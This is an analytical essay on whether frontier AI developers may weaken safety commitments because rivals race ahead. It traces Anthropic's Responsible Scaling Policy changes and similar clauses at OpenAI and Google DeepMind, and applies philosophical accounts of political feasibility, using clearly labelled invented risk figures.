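# May a Careful AI Developer Treat Its Rivals' Racing as a Fixed Fact?

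## The question and how it arises in AI developers' safety policies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, compete with one another, and several say publicly that such systems could help cause a catastrophe. A developer that believes this may want to slow down or pause until its safeguards are good enough. It then has to ask what its competitors would do in the meantime. If they would carry on regardless, a pause by one company may achieve little, and some people in the industry think it would do harm.

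The philosophical dispute is about whether competitors' expected conduct is a constraint on the developer, like a shortage of money or time, or only a prediction that other people will act wrongly. A constraint would limit what the developer can bring about and so, perhaps, what morality can require of it. A prediction of wrongdoing would give grounds for condemning the competitors but not for lowering the standard. Political philosophers have long argued over the same question about selfish citizens and unjust governments. AI developers now face it in practice, because at least one of them has rewritten its safety policy to take account of what it expects its rivals to do.

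### Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it manages catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

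The promise was tied to a series of "AI Safety Levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that each level of capability had a matching set of mitigations, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, under which the levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. According to GovAI, safety frameworks of this kind have also been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

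Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, and blamed a collective action problem. The catastrophic risk the world faces from AI depends on several developers together, and one company's share matters to society only as part of that total. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went on training and releasing systems with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.

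Anthropic wrote only that a lone pause *could* have this result, and it did not estimate the likelihood or the size of the loss. It added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it gave up a commitment because of this forecast. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine more bluntly, in remarks that PC Gamer repeats, that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

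Since February the document has set out two standards in separate columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other lists what "a frontier developer should" do, meaning any frontier developer, for the industry to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic calls these industry-wide recommendations its north star and says it will promote them by example, research and lobbying, but that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

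### When rivals' conduct changes what Anthropic commits to

Anthropic has revised the text four times since then. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors" that gives three scenarios in which the company's commitments depend on what other developers do.

In one scenario, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then commits to the industry-wide standard, requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delaying development and deployment until it has one. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so it needs clear evidence to enter the scenario but only a change of belief to leave it.

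Another scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own work until it can. In the remaining scenario, a competitor has adopted a single safeguard that reduces risk significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. The company will then make "a significant effort" to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything.

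Both promises of delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by the automation of AI research. A model counts if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. In July the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them but the overall rate stayed constant or fell.

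That clarification may soon matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR's comparison is with progress without AI tools, it does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, which depends on the overall pace of progress. Progress is also hard to measure. Anthropic (2026), in its online log of changes to the policy, conceded in February that ruling out an earlier research-automation threshold for its own new model took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Judging a competitor's unreleased model must be even harder, and the company admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

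The three scenarios leave out the case that prompted the rewrite. Suppose that Anthropic and one competitor each have a highly capable model, and that the competitor's safeguards are weak. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because one requires Anthropic to be clearly ahead and the other, to match its competitors, requires all of them to be careful. One careless developer at the frontier is enough to make both commitments inapplicable, however many careful ones there are.

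What remains in that case is mostly a duty to explain. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may argue there that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, and it calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and rests its decision to proceed partly on such an argument, it must also:

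- compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- set out the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
- report what it has done to alert the public and to encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it explicitly. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. Anthropic accepts these requirements in exchange for being able to drop a promise to delay when a rival is careless.

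The company also remains free to pause in any circumstances, as it made explicit in April. In the appendix it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three scenarios, but it does not say that it will. The delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run, which The Straits Times reported on 30 November, looks like a use of this freedom. PC Gamer reported that the new policy had dropped explicit references to pausing, which is too strong for the current text.

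### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI starts from the opposite default. Its Preparedness Framework sets safeguards that apply whatever competitors do, but the company reserves a right to relax them. Under the terms in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

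The two policies have different defaults when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirement stays in force unless another developer's release is confirmed, while Anthropic's commitment to delay takes effect only if there is positive evidence about competitors. OpenAI would also be responding to a release that has already happened, whereas Anthropic has to predict what others will "soon" develop. However, OpenAI says only that it may adjust its requirement, and it judges for itself whether overall risk has risen "meaningfully".

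This clause may not last. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there. The 2025 text was still in use on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that the company's Astra model had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, linked to that text as the framework the company was applying.

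Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said that some of its mitigations would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It therefore presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

### The argument over the change

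Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, advocated the rewrite. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and aspirational goals are a better one. The new policy puts such goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of aims for security, alignment and other safeguards that the company describes as ambitious but achievable. Anthropic says that these are not hard commitments, that it will publicly grade its progress on them, and that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. This defence is partly independent of the argument about rivals, because someone could think that detailed promises about future models are a poor tool even for a company with no competitors.

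In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, accepts that since Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to announce the change in advance. But he argues that people relied on those promises, and that breaking them has made trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between developers and governments. He allows that the original promise may have been a mistake and that Anthropic may have had strong reasons to drop it, but he still thinks the company should face consequences for doing so.

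That objection holds even if Anthropic is right about lone pauses, because a promise can bind someone who would do better, all things considered, had they never made it. Broken promises also affect rivals, since developers who are to stop together will each need reason to believe the others' word. Mowshowitz reports the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. A company that drops its commitment because it expects others to race may give them one more reason to race. It is hard to say how large that effect has been, and Mowshowitz offers no measure of it.

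In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz reads the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and he finds little in it that seems likely to bind the company in any important way, so everything depends on trust. He also argues from the two columns that, because Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic falls short of safe by its own account. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations, at least while it is in the lead, the experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

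Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead partly answers Wildeford's objection, though only for highly capable models. Anthropic hardly denies the gap between the columns, since its promise to acknowledge absolute risk presupposes that it may one day go ahead with models that are dangerous by its own standard. The two sides can therefore agree that such a model would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether the danger obliges the company to stop when others will not.

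In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took the argument further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the industry to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that safe development is possible. Only the first concerns rivals. He adds in passing that the company would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, and he does not make this conditional on what others do. If he means this literally, there is a level of danger at which rivals' conduct would no longer count as a reason to continue. However, he says this in an essay, and the policy contains no such promise.

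Most of the same essay is about how rivals' conduct can change. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market forces push others to adopt it. For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This is in tension with the case for version 3.0, in which competitors' weak safeguards are taken as given. The two can be reconciled, since a rival is much easier to persuade to copy a testing method than to give up months of development. But on Amodei's own account, what rivals do depends partly on what Anthropic does.

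Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that others respond by joining both races. If he is right, Anthropic helped to create some of the pressure that it cites as a reason for not pausing. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead gives the company more influence over others and also accelerates the field.

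### What a developer can do and what it can bring about

The principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant, underlies the policy dispute. If someone ought to do something, then they are able to do it, so nobody is required to do what they cannot do. For example, a doctor cannot be at two bedsides at once, so a doctor who attends to one patient has not failed in a duty to be with both.

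A developer can stop its own training run whatever its competitors plan, but it cannot make the whole industry stop by itself. "Ought implies can" therefore frees it from any duty to guarantee an industry-wide pause, but leaves open whether it ought to pause itself. To conclude that it need not pause because it cannot stop the race, one has to add that the point of pausing was to make the world safer, and that a lone pause would fail to do so or would make the world less safe. Anthropic adds this premise. It argues from what a pause would achieve and never claims to be unable to pause.

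The principle is also disputed in some cases. A man who gambles away borrowed money cannot repay it when it is due, yet many people would say that he still ought to, or at least that his inability is no excuse. If a developer helped cause the race that now makes pausing futile, as Mowshowitz alleges of Anthropic, its position may be closer to the gambler's than to the doctor's.

Philosophers use the term "noncompliance" for an agent's failure to do what morality requires. Here it means racing ahead without adequate safeguards. The term assumes that rivals are morally required not to do this and that they could do otherwise. They can therefore be held responsible for upsetting a company's plans, unlike an earthquake that upsets them just as much.

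Writers on political feasibility divide the constraints on an agent into hard and soft. A hard constraint makes an action or outcome impossible for the agent. Laws of nature are the standard example, but absolute limits on resources also count, since no company can train a model this year on more chips than exist. Soft constraints, such as habits, institutions, commercial incentives and public opinion, make an outcome less likely without ruling it out, and they may change over time.

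A rival's determination to race is a soft constraint on almost any view, because the people who run the company could decide differently and a government could make them. Amodei's "infeasible" is therefore best read as a claim that a general pause is very unlikely, since a claim that it is impossible would be hard to defend. In the few weeks before a release, however, a soft constraint may limit a careful developer as much as a hard one. The way to measure that limit is by how likely the developer is to succeed if it takes the best action open to it.

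### Whose duty is in question

Arguments about rivals' conduct easily slide from one agent's duties to another's. There are three separate questions to ask.

- What do the rivals owe? If they are required not to race without adequate safeguards, their racing is wrong, and it is no less wrong for being predictable. A habitual burglar does not earn a licence to burgle by being reliable.
- What does the careful developer owe, given that the rivals will probably not do their part? Here the prediction can count without excusing anybody. A householder who locks the door is treating burglary as a fact to plan around and has conceded nothing to burglars.
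- What do all developers owe together? A group can have obligations that none of its members could discharge alone, and these may give each member a different share, or a share that depends on what the others do. The group of all developers can stop the race, since it consists of the companies that are running it.

Many bad arguments on this subject come from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. One example is "We could not get everyone to pause, so a general pause is not required," which draws a conclusion about what all developers owe from what one developer can do. Another is "They ought to stop, so we should act as though they will," which bases the careful developer's plans on its rivals' duty. Anthropic's two columns separate the questions better than much of the commentary does. One contains recommendations for every developer, and the other contains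 the company's plan for an industry where others may not follow them. Separating the questions does not settle whether Anthropic plans to do enough.

A small example with invented numbers helps separate these questions. It involves two developers, a careful one that would pause if that made the world safer and a rival that is expected to keep racing. The chance of a catastrophe depends on what both do.

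| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The careful developer pauses | 2% | 12% |
| The careful developer races | 12% | 10% |

Nobody has measured these figures, and they assume a premise that Anthropic relies on and readers may doubt, that one developer racing unchecked is worse than two racing together. If the chance of catastrophe after a lone pause were 8% instead of 12%, pausing would be the safer choice for the careful developer whatever the rival did, and most of the moral difficulty would disappear. The example assumes the harder case. It also treats the two developers alike, with a 12% risk whichever one pauses alone, so neither can claim that its own racing is harmless.

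The lowest risk the developers can reach together is 2%. Looking only at the risk of catastrophe, each would want to do whatever the other does. So two developers who cared only about safety could still end up racing if each was sure enough that the other would. Real developers also care about revenue and prestige, which are not included in the table.

Racing is the safer choice for the careful developer only if its rival is sufficiently likely to race. Suppose for now that the rival will pause with probability *p*, whatever the careful developer does. If the careful developer pauses, the chance of catastrophe is 2% × *p* + 12% × (1 − *p*), or 12% − 10% × *p*. If it races, the chance is 12% × *p* + 10% × (1 − *p*), or 10% + 2% × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in six. Racing is safer when *p* is lower than that, and pausing is safer when it is higher. A developer that takes its rival's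 racing as a fixed fact has set *p* at zero, where racing is safer by two percentage points. If the rival has a one in four chance of pausing, pausing is safer by one percentage point.

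## Rivals' conduct as part of a developer's circumstances

The calculation with *p* assumed that nothing the careful developer did would affect the rival's decision. Without that assumption, the careful developer needs a measure of what it can achieve by its own actions when the result also depends on other people. Philosophers who write about political feasibility have proposed several such measures. Under the most influential one, a rival's determination to race is one of the careful developer's circumstances, like its budget, the law and public opinion.

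Holly Lawford-Smith gave the fullest statement of this account in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012). She asked what people are claiming when they reject a political proposal as infeasible, and she thought they often do so too quickly. A few centuries ago, someone might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and it turned out to be.

### What makes an outcome feasible

Lawford-Smith starts from the commonsense idea that an outcome is feasible if it is possible to bring it about, then adds conditions one at a time. One is that there must be an agent, either a person or an organised group, who can bring it about. If the grapes in a vineyard will soon rot, one picker cannot save the harvest, but a fruit-pickers' union can. A crowd of strangers, however large, is not an agent because it has no procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members.

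AI developers are more like the crowd than the union, since no body decides for all of them when to train and when to stop. On this definition, a general pause is not feasible for "the industry", because the industry is not an agent. It is feasible only if some particular agent could bring it about, such as a government, or one developer whose example the others might follow. Nicholas Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, thinks definitions of this kind have a drawback, because many of the most important questions in politics are about whether a disunited collection of people could become united enough to act. Even if each of them can do their part, he argues, they may not be able to work together.

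The word "can" needs explaining too. For Lawford-Smith, an agent can bring about an outcome if at least one of the actions open to it has a probability above zero of producing that outcome. She then adds a time limit, because what an agent can do later depends on what it does now. People who have not registered cannot vote today, but if registering only takes an online form, it would be odd to call their voting in the next election infeasible. The finished definition is that an outcome is feasible if and only if some agent has, within the relevant period, an action with a positive probability of bringing it about. In symbols:

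BF(O) if and only if ∃A P(O | A) > 0

BF stands for binary feasibility, O for the outcome and A for an action open to some agent. P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the action, and ∃A means at least one such action exists.

Only a hard constraint can reduce that probability to zero. *Political Feasibility* (2012), by Pablo Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, proposes a similar test. As Alan Hamlin quotes it in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017), it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by some action only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint.

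A general pause in AI development easily passes the test, since the rivals' determination to race is only a soft constraint. Almost everything else passes too. Lawford-Smith thinks this is right, because a stricter test for ruling proposals out altogether would exclude very good outcomes that were within reach. She accepts that a test this weak is unlikely to be of much use.

It also fits badly with her view that worldwide carbon neutrality should not count as feasible merely because every country could take steps that would together achieve it, since that would ignore the difficulty of collective action. But one country's example has at least a slight chance of leading all the others to follow, so carbon neutrality passes the binary test. Her solution is to separate the agent whose options we are assessing from the other agents on whom the outcome depends. That separation matters little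 if we ask only whether a probability is above zero, but a great deal if we ask how large it is.

### How feasible an outcome is

Lawford-Smith therefore puts most weight on scalar feasibility, which comes in degrees:

SF(O) = P(O | best A)

The best action is the one that makes the outcome most likely. In her example, how feasible it is for her to break a window depends on the chance that it breaks when she throws a brick at it, not when she stares at it.

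Soft constraints determine how high this probability is. Lawford-Smith lists economic, institutional and cultural constraints, along with other people's psychology and motivation, but not effort. Staging his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may take all of a man's time and money, but it is feasible for him if he has enough of both. Betting on black at roulette takes almost no effort, yet the chance of doubling one's money is slightly below one half. By the same reasoning, a pause that costs a developer most of its revenue is no less feasible than a cheap one with the same chance of success. The cost may still be a reason against pausing, because she treats feasibility as only one consideration in deciding what an agent should do, alongside others such as how good the outcome would be and the risks of pursuing it.

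In the joint paper's comparative version, one outcome is more feasible for one agent than another outcome is for another agent if the first agent is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints and given that each tries. "Tries" differs only slightly in wording from "takes the best action", but the difference matters for a developer that might try half-heartedly or in a badly chosen way.

### Whose unwillingness counts

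The formula assumes that the agent chooses the best action but doesn't assume this of anyone else. Other people's motivation is therefore a soft constraint on the agent's success, but the agent's own unwillingness is not a constraint at all. Lawford-Smith excludes it mainly because people could otherwise reduce their duties by not wanting to perform them, which would let them "off the moral hook". She makes an exception only for very strong pathologies, such as a compulsion that would make the agent fail even if he tried.

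Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving the country, since he only has to decide to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim lifting the restrictions, and he will not do so any time soon. She sees no contradiction in treating Kim's refusal as an obstacle for Australia but not for Kim himself, because the two assessments are about different agents.

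The careful developer is in Australia's position and the rival is in Kim's. Australia could offer visas to North Koreans tomorrow, just as the careful developer could stop its training run, but neither can count on the result that would make the action worthwhile. So the rival's determination to race makes a joint pause less feasible, and with it the low risk that only a joint pause can achieve, but the careful developer can pause unilaterally as easily as before.

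The comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI developers have some influence over each other, while Australia has almost none over Kim. Lawford-Smith says it would be foolish to rely on someone you cannot influence and have no reason to expect to act well. AI developers can influence their rivals because they recruit from the same small pool of people, sell to the same customers and read each other's safety policies. Amodei's hopes for a race to the top depend on this kind of influence. A rival's racing is therefore a soft constraint that the careful developer can partly affect, and the probability in the formula should reflect that influence.

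It is also harder to separate a company's own motivation from other people's than it is for a person. Suppose that a chief executive would like to pause but expects the board to refuse. The board's reluctance lowers the chief executive's chance of success because it is other people's motivation. But the board is part of the company, so its reluctance is the company's own unwillingness and does not count against the company's chance of success. A company that says it could not pause because its directors would never have agreed is using the chief executive's excuse as its own. Outside investors who threaten to withdraw their money are a harder case, since they are separate agents with power over the company's resources. But if the company can survive without their money and would rather not, the obstacle is again its own unwillingness.

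### A rival that pauses only in response

In the running example, suppose now that the rival will keep racing as long as the careful developer does, but might pause if the careful developer pauses first. Let *q* be the probability that it follows. If the careful developer races, both race and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If it pauses first, the chance is 12% − 10% × *q*, by the same calculation as before. The two are equal when *q* is 20%, so pausing first lowers the chance of catastrophe if the rival is more than 20% likely to follow.

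The threshold is well below one half because the stakes are uneven. Pausing first raises the risk from 10% to 12% if the rival ignores the pause, but lowers it to 2% if the rival follows. With two percentage points to lose and eight to gain, pausing first lowers the expected risk if the rival follows more than one time in five. The threshold was one in six when the rival's decision was independent, because the rival might then have paused anyway, and the careful developer's racing would have wasted the chance to cut the risk to 2%.

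A rival that will pause only if a developer does has to know that the developer has paused. If the developer stops training quietly, outsiders may think it has run into technical trouble or is about to release something. The rival has much better evidence if the developer announces the stop and lets independent inspectors confirm it. Suppose the silent stop has a 5% chance of getting the rival to pause, and the public, verified stop has a 30% chance. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

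| What the careful developer does | Chance that the rival pauses | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 0% | 10% |
| Stops silently | 5% | 11.5% |
| Stops publicly, with independent verification | 30% | 9% |

A developer that had considered only stopping silently would conclude that pausing makes the world more dangerous. It would be right about stopping silently, but the conclusion wouldn't carry over to other ways of pausing. The chance of a joint pause is 5% if this developer stops silently and 30% if it takes the best action open to it, and the feasibility of a joint pause is the higher figure. Anyone who argues that a pause would fail because rivals will keep racing therefore has to show that the most persuasive form of pause would fail, even if the developer has never seriously considered that form.

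This conclusion has two limits. First, the public stop has to be available in time. If agreeing on inspectors takes months and the rival will release its model in six weeks, the developer cannot make a verified stop in time, and the lower figure may be the right one. Second, the most feasible outcome is not always the one to pursue. If the public stop had only a 15% chance of persuading the rival to pause, it would still be the best of the three actions for bringing about a joint pause, but it would leave the chance of catastrophe at 10.5%, higher than if the developer raced. An outcome can also be worth pursuing when it will probably not happen, as the 30% case shows.

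Hamlin adds that actions which are each feasible alone may not be feasible together, because they use up the same resources. Anthropic's case against a lone pause rests partly on this problem. The company fears that it could not both pause and do safety research on the most advanced models for long, though it can do either. The best action is then the best overall plan, so the 9% has to account for the harm to later safety research before anyone compares it with the 10%.

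### Rivals that excuse themselves

Lawford-Smith raises a worry about her own account. Suppose she wants to start a joint enterprise and strongly believes that another person will not do his part. She will then arrange things so that the enterprise can succeed without him. He is now "off the hook" for taking part because he decided to be someone nobody can trust.

She replies that this may trouble the moral philosopher but is not a problem for feasibility. The unreliable person may be to blame for his character, and he may also have secondary duties because nobody could draw him into the original one. The enterprise is still more likely to succeed if its organiser does not depend on him.

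The reply works for the vineyard, where others can pick the unreliable worker's share. It works less well for AI development, because the careful developer often cannot arrange a safe outcome without the rival. A pause that leaves out the one company determined to race is a unilateral pause, which carries a 12% chance of catastrophe in the running example. By refusing to cooperate, the untrustworthy rival takes away an outcome the others could have had, in addition to leaving them its share of the work.

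The account also excuses such a rival less than the phrase "off the hook" suggests. The rival cannot excuse its own conduct by citing its determination to race, because that determination is its own motivation. If a careful developer would match a pause, a joint pause is highly feasible for the rival, perhaps more so than for anyone else. The rival's reputation may give others good reason to stop inviting it to negotiations, but it does not reduce what the rival can do.

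Lawford-Smith's account does not make the rival's racing permissible. The careful developer's calculation includes the probability that the rival will race, and that probability would be the same whether or not the rival had a good reason to race.

### Obstacles to trying

David Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects to the assumption that the agent tries. It leaves out everything that stops an agent from trying, and in ordinary speech people often call something infeasible for such reasons. He quotes a former Indian civil servant who said it was not feasible for India to do more about climate change than reduce emissions voluntarily. On Wiens's reading, the civil servant was treating the Indian government's reluctance to give up economic growth as a constraint. Lawford-Smith excludes such reluctance for a moral reason. Wiens thinks this is premature because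 it presupposes that the concept of feasibility is meant to mark the limits of obligation, which he regards as an open question.

He also points out that an agent can fail to try without being lazy or selfish. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, decent people who are afraid and dislike risk may be unable to motivate themselves to try. He suggests the breakdown of international economic cooperation between the two world wars as an example. Two AI developers who would each pause if they trusted the other would be in much the same situation.

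Lawford-Smith's account already covers most of this case. Fear of pausing alone is reasonable insofar as the other developer is unlikely to follow, and her formula includes that likelihood. A careful developer that puts the chance of a response at 15% has a good reason not to stop first, whether or not it is afraid. The accounts differ when a developer puts the chance at 40%, so that pausing first would cut the risk to 8%, but is still too afraid to pause. On Wiens's account, this kind of fear may be one of the limits on what is feasible, while on Lawford-Smith's, the joint pause is as feasible as before and the developer is failing to attempt something it could.

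If the question is what the careful developer owes, Lawford-Smith's answer is better, since otherwise a company could reduce its obligations by being timid. Wiens's objection has more force if the question is what will happen. A government that wants both companies to pause would be unwise to assume that either will try. But Lawford-Smith can agree, because the companies' motivation is other people's motivation from the government's point of view, and therefore a soft constraint on the government's plans.

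Wiens's own proposal extends an idea from economics, the production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of what an economy can produce with the resources it has. He counts motivation, technology and institutions as resources alongside money. An outcome is feasible only if people could achieve it with the resources they have or could build up from them. Motivation is scarce, though people can create more of it, for instance by using institutions to cultivate better dispositions. He also doubts that soft constraints are entirely soft, since there must be some hard limit to the money or institutional capacity that anyone can obtain. Renan Silva, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends Gilabert and Lawford-Smith against the charge that their distinction between hard and soft constraints is a false one. Wiens says that none of his objections gives a conclusive reason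 to reject their approach.

His picture does bring out the reasons behind a probability, which a single number can hide. A developer may put the chance of a response at 5% because the rival's leaders are set on racing, or because nobody has yet spent any money or effort on giving them a reason to stop. There is an obvious way to raise the chance only in the second case.

### Which facts to hold fixed

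In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery denies that there is a single correct answer to whether something is feasible, or how feasible it is, because the answer depends on which facts we hold fixed. For example, introducing participatory democracy, in which citizens take a direct part in government, is probably infeasible given present public opinion, parties and voting rules, but may well be feasible if those can change and only the deeper facts of human nature stay the same. Each choice of facts gives "feasible" a different meaning, and Guillery sees no reason to think that one of these meanings is the right one for every moral question.

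Whether a small political party that favours participatory democracy should treat other people's views as fixed depends on what it is deciding. If it is deciding whether to assemble a coalition for a vote in the present parliament, it should treat the other parties' views as fixed, and it may find that it has no duty to try, because the effort would be wasted. If it is deciding whether to campaign over many years to change public opinion, it makes no sense to treat that opinion as fixed.

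When a careful developer decides whether to release a model next month, it can reasonably treat most of its rivals' plans as fixed. It cannot do so when deciding whether to support an inspection scheme or negotiate with other companies, because the purpose of both is to change those plans. A claim such as "a general pause is infeasible because others will race" may be true for the release decision, but it would be a mistake to reuse it as a reason not to negotiate.

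Lawford-Smith can accept much of this. Her definition has a time limit, and the best action under it may be one that changes what rivals do, so the probability already varies with the period and the plan. Guillery's stronger objection is about motivation. Someone with a pathological fear of heights may be unable to walk across a plank over a deep chasm, and it sounds wrong to call the crossing feasible for that person. But someone who will start a book review, get distracted and give up is still able to write it. Guillery argues that an account based on what would happen if the agent tried has trouble with both cases. If trying means performing the necessary actions, even the phobia doesn't make the crossing infeasible. If it means only setting out to perform them, an ordinary lack of persistence is enough to make the review infeasible.

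A developer can be in the same position as the book reviewer. Suppose a company expects to start a pause but abandon it after two months under commercial pressure. If trying means only starting, a lasting pause is infeasible for the company, which has excused itself by predicting its own weakness. Lawford-Smith avoids this result by assuming the best action, which is to pause and keep to it. But a rival deciding whether to follow has no reason to assume this. It will respond to the pause it expects, which may lower *q*. The company's weakness would then count against the pause after all, through its effect on how others behave.

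Guillery also requires that an agent be able to bring about an outcome through competence rather than by a fluke. A snooker player who makes a difficult shot one time in eight can feasibly make it in about eight attempts, but not in one. By that standard, a joint pause with a 30% chance of success might not count as feasible for a developer with a single opportunity. But in the running example, attempting the pause would still reduce the chance of catastrophe. This seems a good reason to keep considering an option even if it is judged infeasible, and it supports Lawford-Smith's preference for treating feasibility as a matter of degree.

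The 30% can mean two things. The rival's response may really be a matter of chance, or the rival may already be disposed to follow or to ignore a pause, and the careful developer can't tell which. In the second case, a joint pause is either well within the developer's power or beyond it, and the 30% reflects only what the developer doesn't know. It would then make sense to find out more before deciding, if there were time.

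### The view from inside the decision

Federico Zuolo (2024), in *Making sense of feasibility constraints*, objects that the accounts of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith and of Wiens describe constraints in the third person, when their purpose is to guide an agent who has to act. He sorts constraints by what obstructs the agent. Laws of nature are Barriers, shortages of resources are Limitations, limits of ability are Boundaries, and other people's unwillingness is a Rubber Wall. He thinks these distinctions let us ask how an agent should respond to each kind of constraint.

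The charge is a little unfair to Lawford-Smith, who usually assesses feasibility from the perspective of the agent whose project it is. But the classification adds something to her formula, in which a 5% chance of success counts the same whether the obstacle is a shortage of chips or a stubborn competitor. A developer short of chips can only buy more or do without, but it can argue with a competitor, offer it terms, expose it to criticism or ask a government to restrain it. These responses are part of the search for the best action, and a developer that classes its rivals with its hardware is likely to overlook some of them.

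Southwood takes the agent's perspective further in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, arguing that the role of feasibility claims is to settle which actions are fit for an agent to deliberate about. He takes deliberating to mean working out what to do by making a decision, and people can normally decide only what they themselves will do. For example, the small island state of Tuvalu would be mistaken to deliberate about whether to resolve the Israel-Palestine conflict single-handedly, because no decision it made could settle the matter.

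Southwood also rejects accounts based on what would happen if the agent tried. His counterexample is Alarice, a concert pianist so averse to the tune *Chopsticks* that she cannot decide to play it. She would play it easily if she tried, so on those accounts playing it is feasible for her. Southwood thinks it is not, because no decision she makes will ever lead to it. The case is a problem for Lawford-Smith, whose exception for pathologies covers people who would fail even if they tried, and so does not cover Alarice. But it gives a developer little excuse, because companies often decide to delay products, and a strong preference for revenue is nothing like a phobia. And Southwood holds that an action remains open to someone who is virtually certain never to choose it.

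On Southwood's view, the careful developer can decide whether to pause, so pausing is feasible for it whatever its rival does. The developer cannot decide whether the whole industry will pause, and Southwood would think it as misplaced for the developer to decide against a general pause as to decide in favour of one. The rival's racing is then a reason for or against the developer's own pause, to be weighed with its other reasons. Southwood strictly distinguishes such reasons from infeasibility, which removes an action from consideration and is never a reason against it.

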